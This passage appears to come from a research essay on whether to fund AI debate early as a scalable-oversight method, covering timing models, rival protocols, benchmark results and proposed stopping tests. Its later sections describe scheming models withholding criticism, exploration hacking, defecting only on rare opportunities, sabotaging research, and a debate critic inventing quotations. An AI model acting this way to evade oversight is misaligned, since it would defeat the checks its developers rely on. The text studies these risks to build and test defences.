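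Carlsmith lists debate among the methods that could help people evaluate AI research. A company that plans to have AI systems build debate at the last moment may be unable to tell whether the resulting protocol is any good, because it needs debate to tell good AI research from bad. A mistake could also do more harm here than elsewhere. If flattery or reward hacking spoils an attempt to build a more capable model, the company can try again, but it might not get a second chance if they spoil a safety case.

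*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) explains why the mistakes might be hard to find. Training rewards AI systems that do research for producing work that people approve of, so the remaining errors tend to be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch. These may be harder to spot than errors in human research. The paper focuses on tasks that have no clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed, such as deciding what to measure when nobody can measure a model's alignment directly.

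The circularity is only partial, however, because much research on debate is ordinary science, and a company can test a protocol on problems with known answers whether a person or an AI designed it. Carlsmith himself is hopeful that AI systems can do much of this empirical work, including testing and improving scalable oversight, and that the results will later help people check the conceptual research. He also thinks this only requires AI that matches the best human researchers, whose work is easier to evaluate than that of a superhuman AI.

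His argument supports having some way to check the research before handing it over, but the first version could be modest. A company with a simple form of debate and a judge it has measured could use them to examine an AI's proposal for a better form. Without either, it would have to rely on its reviewers, who would probably be very busy then.

### Does early human work multiply what AI does later?

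People who favour waiting often treat safety research as a fixed amount of work, of which people do a little now and AI systems will do much more later. A forum post, *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research*, calls this the additive model and contrasts it with a multiplicative one, in which people's understanding determines how much useful work they can get from AI.

If people contribute 10 units of research now and AI will contribute 100 later, doing nothing now loses 10 of 110 units, or 9%, under the additive model. If early work instead makes people 50% better at directing and judging AI researchers, those 100 units become 150, and doing nothing loses a third of the total. The post suggests that early research could be worth ten times as much when it matters, but this is a guess.

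A commenter replied that people who want AI to solve a problem should work on scalable oversight, including debate, before they work on the problem itself. Safely supervising a more capable model would help with everyone's problem, unlike expertise in a single subject. The post's author objected that nobody can measure the chance of catastrophe well enough to say that oversight has made a model safe to use. That criticism of precise safety claims is fair, but debate could still be worth having even if it only helped people find more errors.

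The August experiment gives some evidence on both sides. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from an idea supplied by a human expert and let the AI researchers choose their own direction in 30 others, and the results were about the same. This counts against the view that AI researchers need human guidance. But all 60 runs began with a survey of published research, presumably written almost entirely by people. When the team removed that survey from a run on flattery, the score fell from 29.4% to 20.7%. That is only a hint from a single run, but 98% of the methods proposed for flattery followed one approach published in 2023. People had also built all the benchmarks.

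This suggests that early work is most likely to lead to further work if AI researchers can build on it, as they can with published failures, shared software and test problems with reliable answers. Expert guidance given when the need arises may add much less.

### When to spend, in one model

Gan's paper addresses the timing question with a mathematical model of an AI company that divides its computing power between making AI more capable, making it safer and serving customers. Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, and the risk of catastrophe in each month is multiplied by e^(−S). Adding about 0.69 to S halves all the risk still to come. The company starts with 50% of its computing power in capability research, 5% in safety and 45% in serving customers, and the takeoff lasts 18 months.

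Gan takes his main inputs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the chance of catastrophe is 75% if nothing changes. If the company permanently moves about 10 percentage points of its computing power from customers to safety research, the chance falls to 57.7%. If it gives up the same total amount of customer service, but mostly at the beginning, the chance falls to 51.0%. Under that plan, more than a third of all its computing power goes to safety research at first, and the share is back to 5% by the time AI is halfway to the end point.

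Spending early helps because knowledge gained at the start reduces the risk in every later month. Customers also lose less when the company takes computing power from weak models than when it takes it from strong ones. Because progress speeds up, its halfway point falls about 15 months into the 18 by Gan's formulas, and the remaining three months contain three quarters of the danger. A company that did most of its safety research in those last months would be learning while the danger was highest.

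Gan also asked whether it is a mistake to commit to a plan before knowing how well safety research works. He tried 13 possibilities, including some where safety research is less productive or its results carry over poorly to stronger models. In the ten where safety research doesn't also make AI more capable, the best fixed plan was within 0.15 percentage points of the plan a fully informed regulator would have chosen from the same set. The cost of a plan is the same whether or not the research succeeds, and the ranking of the plans hardly changes.

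When safety research also advances capability, the fixed plan can be 5.9 points worse. Debate might well be this kind of research, because a better reward for hard-to-check work should make models more useful as well as safer. But in that case the fixed plan spends too little on safety. The research offsets part of its cost by making better models available sooner, and an informed regulator would have put the savings into more safety.

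These results depend on strong assumptions. Gan assumes that a single company faces no rivals that react to its actions, that the danger ends with the takeoff, and, in the main version of the model, that safety knowledge never goes out of date. He also assumes that safety research works, setting its productivity so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. He describes his results as consequences of these judgements, not as estimates.

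Two limitations matter particularly for debate. First, the plan commits computing power to safety research in general, so a company following it could drop debate after a month and try something else. The result therefore supports committing computing power to safety early, but doesn't show that debate should get any of it. Second, the advice to commit it early could reverse if safety research became productive fast enough. Its productivity would have to rise at least 3.16-fold during the takeoff, and even that might not be enough. People who expect AI systems to take over the research predict this kind of speed-up, but Gan's model can't predict whether it will happen.

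### Replacing encryption before anyone can break it

Cryptographers have already faced a decision of this kind. A large enough quantum computer could break the encryption that protects most internet traffic, but nobody has built one. The mathematician Michele Mosca summed up the problem in an inequality. Trouble is coming if

x + y > z

where x is how long data has to stay secret, y is how long it takes to replace the encryption and z is how long until someone can break it. If medical records have to stay secret for ten years, the replacement takes eight and a quantum computer is 15 years away, then an eavesdropper can store records sent in the last three years before the replacement and read them while they are still sensitive.

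In this inequality, y corresponds to the lead time for developing debate and z to the time until the harm begins. x is closest to the head start debate needs, because debate has to shape a model during training. A company that finishes developing debate just after training a dangerous model is too late, just as it is too late to encrypt a file after an eavesdropper has copied it.

The US standards agency NIST asked for new encryption methods in 2016 and published its first three finished standards in 2024. Hiring more people at the end could not have saved much of that time, because outsiders needed years to try to break the candidates. One candidate, SIKE, was still under consideration in 2022 when two researchers broke it in about an hour on an ordinary computer. The error in the 2025 debate proof is a smaller example. Both cases support publishing a method well before anyone depends on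 it.

Debate protocols differ from post-quantum encryption in several ways. Cryptographers had known since 1994 which encryption a quantum computer would break, so they could be confident that the new standards would be needed if such a machine arrived. Nobody can be as confident that more capable AI will make debate necessary. A finished encryption standard also needs little further work, while a company has to train new debaters and measure its judges again for each generation of models. Finally, debate researchers have more reason than cryptographers had in 2016 to think that waiting a few years would let them hand the work to a machine, at least the parts that a machine can score.

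## How the investment could go unused

Debate might never have a decisive use, for any of four reasons: a cheaper method might do the same job, debate might fail once the debaters are far more capable than the judge, it might not prevent the failure people fear most, or developers might decline to pay for it. The formula for the value of an early start accounts for rival methods in b and for failures of debate in w, but it assumes that a company that needs debate will use it. If the chance of the company using it were only 50%, the gain in the first example would fall from 20 to 10 and the net value from 15 to 5.

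### Cheaper ways to do the same job

The simplest alternative to debate is a single critique from an ordinary model not trained to win debates. In experiments by Elasky and colleagues, judges rarely changed their verdict after the critic's first message, so a company that only wants to check individual answers may not need the rest of a debate.

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) replaces the contest between models with a process borrowed from human mediation. Two models that disagree work together to find the crux, the premise or step on which their disagreement depends. If one says that 70 of the numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 2 or 5 and the other says 60, they might discover that they differ only on whether to count the ten multiples of 10 once or twice. In each round, each model keeps its answer or adopts the other's.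 The discussion ends when they agree or after five rounds. A weaker judge then reads it and answers the question.

The team used 620 multiple-choice questions on which two strong models had disagreed and one of them was right. The questions came from GPQA, SuperGPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, which are hard even for experts. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and a small Google model, Gemma-3-4B. In the debates, each model had to defend its original answer for five rounds. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

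| Help given to the judge | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.2 | 19.9 | 19.6 |
| Debate | 52.2 | 46.3 | 49.2 |
| Two separate arguments, no exchange | 59.3 | 54.6 | 57.0 |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5 | 67.6 | 62.1 |
| No judge: always trust the better model | 64.4 | 64.9 | 64.6 |

Debate performed poorly. One of the two answers was always right, so a judge guessing at random would have scored 50%. Disagreement resolution beat debate in 10 of the 12 combinations of models, judge and question set.

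However, the judge contributed very little to that success. When the two models agreed, GPT-4o-mini accepted their answer in 605 of 607 cases. The method was therefore about as accurate as the models' agreements, and in more than a third of cases they agreed on the wrong answer. A company that trusted the better model would have done slightly better on average, provided it knew which one that was. The models' stated confidence didn't help either. The published scores imply that GLM-4.6's stated confidence was high at least nine times in ten, whether its choice was right or wrong.

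Jiang and colleagues assume that the models generally follow instructions and reason reliably. They say debate and disagreement resolution are similarly vulnerable to a dishonest model, but they didn't test this or train any models with either method. Training could make disagreement resolution more vulnerable than debate. If developers rewarded agreement, two models could earn the reward by agreeing on a convincing falsehood, whereas debate rewards one of them for exposing it. In the one pairing where the team varied the judge's ability, disagreement resolution was 6.3 points ahead of debate with the weakest judges but about three points behind with stronger ones.

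The 2024 DeepMind study *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* gives some evidence of how much an opponent helps judges. When a single model could choose which answer to defend, judges were about as likely to believe it when it was wrong as when it was right. When the model faced an opponent, judges accepted fewer of its wrong answers but also slightly fewer of its right ones, and their overall accuracy was a little lower.

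Giving an AI adviser an opponent can lower a judge's accuracy when the adviser is rarely wrong and raise it when the adviser is wrong more often. Suppose a judge who hears only the adviser accepts 95% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones, and that these rates fall to 88% and 50% when there is an opponent. If the adviser is right 90% of the time, the judge is correct 86.5% of the time without an opponent and 84.2% with one. If the adviser is right only 60% of the time, those figures become 61% and 72.8%.

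A person can also question a single model in a more disciplined way, as in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*. The person asks for particular details and checks them, accepting the claim only after enough checks succeed and rejecting it if any check fails. If a conference schedule breaks one of its 20 requirements, an organiser who checks one at random has a 1 in 20 chance of finding the problem, however cleverly the model argues. The paper proves that such checks can keep the chance of accepting a false claim below a chosen limit, even if people sometimes make mistakes.

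The guarantee requires a known chance that each check will expose an error. If that chance is 1 in 20, the organiser needs 59 random checks to cut the risk of accepting a bad schedule to 5%, even though checking the whole list would take only 20. The method does better on matrix multiplication, where a quick random test catches a wrong answer at least half the time. Under assumed rates of human error, five such tests limit the risk of accepting a wrong answer to 3.3%, compared with 6.2% for a person who does the whole multiplication once. A research report has no list of requirements where any possible mistake would break at least one, so nobody could calculate the risk in the same way.

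The paper's experiments used AI models instead of people and didn't include the formal checks. Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 about graduate-level science. Answers that Haiku accepted and Sonnet had never changed were right 93.5% of the time, compared with 51.1% for the rest. On Humanity's Last Exam, which is much harder, Haiku accepted 32.1% of Sonnet's wrong first answers and only 25.0% of its right ones. Questioning one model can therefore fail, as debate can, when the subject is too hard for the judge.

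These rival methods lower b most for models that make honest mistakes on tasks that are easy to check, and better formal verification lowers it further for mathematics. They are weaker substitutes for debate when a model might argue for something false, or when thousands of rounds of training give it time to find the kinds of errors the judge misses.

### A gap too wide for the judge

Debate might also work in trials and then fail on the systems that most need supervision. After a debate, Jiang and colleagues' weaker judge, Gemma-3-4B, chose the right answer between 41% and 52% of the time, depending on the models and questions, which is about what guessing would achieve. Elasky and colleagues likewise found that debate helped only when the judge was above a minimum level of ability.

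The theory doesn't yet solve this problem. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) funding programme, the Alignment Project, describes all the current protocols as insufficient in some way. Prover-estimator debate, for example, needs stable arguments, but the agenda expects most real arguments to include at least one unstable step. One such step is how an AI interprets a research question. If it misunderstands the question at the outset, ten good pieces of evidence about the wrong question won't make its answer correct. The proofs assume that everyone, including the estimator, already knows how such steps should turn out, which AISI calls unrealistic for debates in ordinary language. And if a question has no perfect answer, the theorems allow any result.

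Supporters can reply that debate doesn't have to work forever. Shah, who co-wrote the 2024 study, usually thinks of it as a method that should last until AI systems make human researchers obsolete, and he adds that powerful AI systems could eventually take over the judging. That goal is more realistic, but it means a company might use debate only briefly. In the first example, a company that waits is two years late. If debate were useful for only half a year before models became too capable for it, that company would miss the whole period, but its expected loss would be only 5. Starting early costs an extra 5, so it would only break even.

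### Whether debate would stop a scheming model

In the comments on DeepMind's post about the 2024 study, Joe Collman expected that before research on debate produced something that really worked, it would produce something that seemed to work but failed catastrophically (*All of Joe Collman's Comments + Replies*). He said that debate didn't seem to address the failures that worried him, such as scheming. He knew of no research likely to show when debate would fail catastrophically, and had seen no argument that it would give clearer warnings than other methods. He added that little of this was specific to debate.

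Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, disagreed. He thought debate would probably work well enough against schemers slightly smarter than people if the stakes were low and the model did not avoid exploring good strategies. Under those conditions, he argued, even a schemer would have to be as convincing as it could on most questions, because training would remove any other behaviour.

Suppose Bob wants Alice's sabotage to succeed, so he keeps quiet about a fault he has found, and loses. In another sample of the same debate, he points out the fault and wins. Training then makes the second response more likely, whatever Bob wants. Roger also compared the judge's position to his own. If two people much smarter than him debated a technical topic, he would expect to reach a much better conclusion than he could alone, with enough practice as a judge.

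Roger recognised two gaps in this reasoning. The first is exploration hacking, where Bob never makes a criticism, so training cannot reward him for it. The second is that a schemer might behave well almost all the time and hold back only when it sees a real opportunity. If that happened in one debate in 100,000, a training run of 50,000 debates would have a 61% chance of including no such case.

Roger suggested testing debate by experiment. Researchers could train models to sabotage research despite the company's precautions, in fields that resemble AI alignment but where people can tell whether the research succeeded. If the sabotage usually worked, debate would have failed the test before anyone relied on it.

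Mild evidence already supports Roger's view. When DeepMind told Alice to give wrong answers, debate training soon had her giving right ones. But she still gave some right answers for training to reward, so the experiment didn't test a model determined to withhold them.

Roger is more convincing about whether debate can help against scheming at all, because he explains how it would work and how to test it. Collman's worry about warnings is harder to answer, because a test using models trained to sabotage may reveal little about a more capable model that develops its own plans. This is another reason to rely on debate only in low-stakes settings.

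### Developers might not pay for it

A working method could still go unused because it takes too much computing power to train. DeepMind devoted about half of each training batch to the critic and gained two percentage points of peak accuracy. A company in a hurry might accept a slightly worse model, or concentrate on tasks that a program can score. No use in production has been documented in the eight years since the original proposal, but this isn't strong evidence that companies aren't interested, because language models could barely hold a debate for most of that time.

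Companies also have a commercial reason to use debate. It should make models better at tasks without automatic scores, and customers would pay for that. Shah would like to get more useful work out of smaller models because he thinks a smaller model is less likely to scheme than an equally competent larger one.

Companies may develop debate without a charity's help if it is profitable, and may ignore a protocol the charity has paid for if it isn't. Outside money does the most good when a method is expensive to develop but cheap to use. For example, if debate cost $20 million to develop and were worth $8 million to each of five companies, no company would pay for it alone, but all five would use it, for a total benefit of $40 million. Debate partly fits this description because companies can share protocols, software and audit methods, but each has to train its own debaters.

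### What early work costs

No funder appears to have published how much it spends on debate. The grant-maker Coefficient Giving awarded Resolution $160 million for alignment research in general. An equal split among Resolution's six starting areas would give scalable oversight about $27 million, but there is no reason to expect an equal split, and debate would get only part of scalable oversight's share. Coefficient Giving also supported Elasky and colleagues, who received free use of AI models from the company Thinking Machines. The University of Chicago and the US National Science Foundation helped pay for the work on disagreement resolution. AISI invites research on debate in its agenda, which lists no funding amounts, and DeepMind and Anthropic pay for their own experiments.

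Skilled researchers may be scarcer than money. A researcher who spends a year on debate can't spend it monitoring AI systems or studying their internal workings, so the cost of debate should include what that person would have achieved elsewhere. If each unit spent on debate would have done three units of good in another project, the extra cost of starting early in the first example would rise from 5 to 15, and the net value would fall from 15 to 5.

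Debate also trains models to persuade. DeepMind's critic learned to invent quotations when that helped it win. Because the same model plays Alice, it might use those tricks on users. Training two separate models would reduce that risk but take more memory. A developer could also measure, before and after debate training, how often a model talks people into false beliefs, and stop if the rate goes up.

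False assurance could do more damage, because people who feel safer may take more risks. Collman asked researchers to take more account of this effect, known as risk compensation. Shah replied that the same argument would imply that most safety work in other fields is harmful. He doubted that anyone had worried much about risk compensation when deciding whether to put seat belts in cars, and he thought the effect was too small to change which research people should do.

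Collman answered that his concern was more like car designers and regulators becoming careless once seat belts exist than like drivers speeding up. Officials who saw several companies' safety teams working on debate might assume experts considered it sufficient. He expected people to misjudge AI more badly than cars because developers can build AI without understanding it and some failures would leave no chance to learn from them.

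A company could cancel the safety benefit of debate by making more risky deployments. Suppose debate lowers the chance of catastrophe in each deployment from 3% to 2%. The overall risk still rises if the company makes more than one and a half times as many such deployments as it would have without debate. That seems unlikely if managers know the true figures, but not if they believe debate has reduced the risk to almost nothing. Shah's view is reasonable for debate research that reports its failures prominently, and Collman's worry applies when a company exaggerates what debate can do.

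Collman, who favoured stronger measures, including international coordination, also feared that partial solutions such as debate would weaken support for them. Shah put the chance of a complete ban on advanced AI research below 5%, so he didn't think working on debate meant giving up much.

### What would survive

Some of the work would still be useful even if no developer ever adopted debate. Critics could help people find mistakes in code and reports. Test problems with hidden answers could reveal reward hacking under any training method. Judge audits would help wherever a weaker judge relies on stronger models. For instance, an audit of disagreement resolution would quickly show that the judge accepts nearly everything the models agree on.

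Some of the theory would also be useful even if debate were never used. AISI's agenda includes the problem of telling whether pieces of evidence are independent. Suppose an AI supports a claim with ten studies, each of which has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. If all ten analyse the same survey, that chance could be as high as 20%. Anyone who relies on AI research needs to know which case applies.

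The agenda also covers "unexploitable search", which aims to stop a model from choosing among equally acceptable answers in a way that serves a hidden purpose. It also examines how a weak, trusted verifier can learn from a strong, untrusted model. Trained debaters and finely tuned word limits would have much less value outside debate.

These benefits could justify an early start that would otherwise be slightly too expensive. With a lead time of 1.25 years, starting early cost an extra 5 and produced a net loss of 2.5. If half of all spending on debate produced something equally valuable for other purposes, it would offset that loss. A share that high is plausible for spending on critics, audits and theory, but not for repeatedly training debaters.

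### Backing a technique before its best use is known

Shah gave a more general defence of debate in his discussion with the researcher who doubted that debate prevents catastrophes. They were considering whether debate could help train a monitor, a model that watches another AI for dangerous actions. The other researcher thought it couldn't, because dangerous actions are so rare that developers have to create artificial examples to train a monitor, and they already know which of those examples are meant to be dangerous.

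Shah suggested two ways debate might still help. A developer could use it to train a good general reasoner and then simply instruct that model to act as a monitor. Such a model might be less likely to rely on superficial features of the artificial examples. Debate could also correct the examples' labels. Some actions that developers intend to be dangerous turn out to be harmless, and a monitor trained on the wrong labels would raise false alarms.

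He then offered a broader explanation for their disagreement. Some techniques have a good general argument and several fairly interesting uses but no very compelling one, while others have a few compelling uses but less general promise. Shah tends to favour the first kind more than his critic does, because he expects people to find better uses for it than they have so far.

It is sensible to expect basic research to have uses that nobody has discovered yet. Nobody could have listed the best uses of the laser when it was new. But people can defend almost any disappointing project this way, and no experiment can prove that the undiscovered uses don't exist. The argument is more persuasive if new uses keep appearing and some of them work.

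Ron Adner and Daniel Levinthal described a similar problem in business in *What Is Not a Real Option* (2004). An option is valuable because its holder can abandon it. An oil lease is easy to abandon because the price of oil is public and the company can let the lease expire if the price is too low. A new technology is much harder to abandon because its results depend partly on what the company does. If the technology fails in one market, managers can try another or change the design. They can rarely prove that it will never succeed, so a project that began as a small option may never end.

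Debate could easily follow this path. If it failed on research reports, its developers could move to legal documents, change the protocol or wait for a better judge. Each decision might be reasonable, since the theory advanced by changing the rules after failures. But the savings from staged spending disappear if a company continues after the early test fails. In the first example, the net value then falls from 17.4 to 15. If the company then spends another 20 trying to rescue a method that doesn't work, the net value drops to 9.

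Adner and Levinthal propose limiting in advance which markets and designs a project may explore. This makes failure easier to recognise but gives up some of the flexibility that makes a new technology attractive.

### When to stop and when to spend more

No developer or funder seems to have published such limits for debate, so the conditions below are an original proposal. They draw on experiments by DeepMind, by Elasky and colleagues, and by others, but the thresholds are matters of judgement.

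| Test | Spend more if | Cut back if |
|---|---|---|
| Compare debate with cheaper methods on about 800 labelled answers | Debate is at least 5 points more accurate than the best alternative | Debate has no lead in two successive generations of models |
| Train a model by debate on an open-ended task, with hidden expert labels | In three runs, accuracy stays within 2 points of its peak and the judge stays accurate | Reward still rises while accuracy falls after a year of changes to the rules |
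| Use judges that are further and further behind the debaters | Debate still helps, and the judge does its own checking in at least 75% of correct verdicts | Debate stops helping at a smaller gap than the company expects to face |
| Train models to sabotage research or withhold criticism | Judges accept fewer than 6% of deliberately wrong answers | Models keep withholding criticism throughout training and no test detects it |
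| Offer the finished method to developers | At least one uses it to train a deployed model | None uses it within two years of a successful open-ended trial |

The 5-point threshold is about the smallest gain that an audit of this size can reliably detect. The 75% threshold falls between the results from two pairings. Checking was involved in 53% of correct verdicts in the pairing where debate didn't help and in 91% where it did. The 6% comes from *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, in which Sonnet was told to defend wrong answers to the graduate-level science questions and Haiku accepted 6.1% of them without any debate. The figure was 9.1% when Sonnet was also told that its questioner was a smaller model and that it should maintain a convincing defence, although the difference could be due to chance. A fair comparison would test debate on the same questions.

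Failing one test shouldn't always end the project. If models can withhold criticism without anyone noticing, a company should not use debate in a safety case, but it might use it for spot checks. If debate fails on computer code, it could still work on research reports. To avoid searching endlessly for a suitable task, the company should name two or three kinds of task at the start and stop if debate fails on all of them. Even then, it could keep the critics, audits and test problems that other methods need.

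The researchers building the protocol shouldn't have access to the final test. Collman pointed out that a team that keeps adjusting a method until it passes its tests is doing much the same as training a model to pass them. The tests then no longer give independent evidence that the method works. Someone outside the team should therefore hold back a set of problems, use it only a few times, and have authority to cut the budget. These conditions will sometimes end a project that needed only one more change to succeed, and a company that wants to treat debate as an option has to accept that risk.
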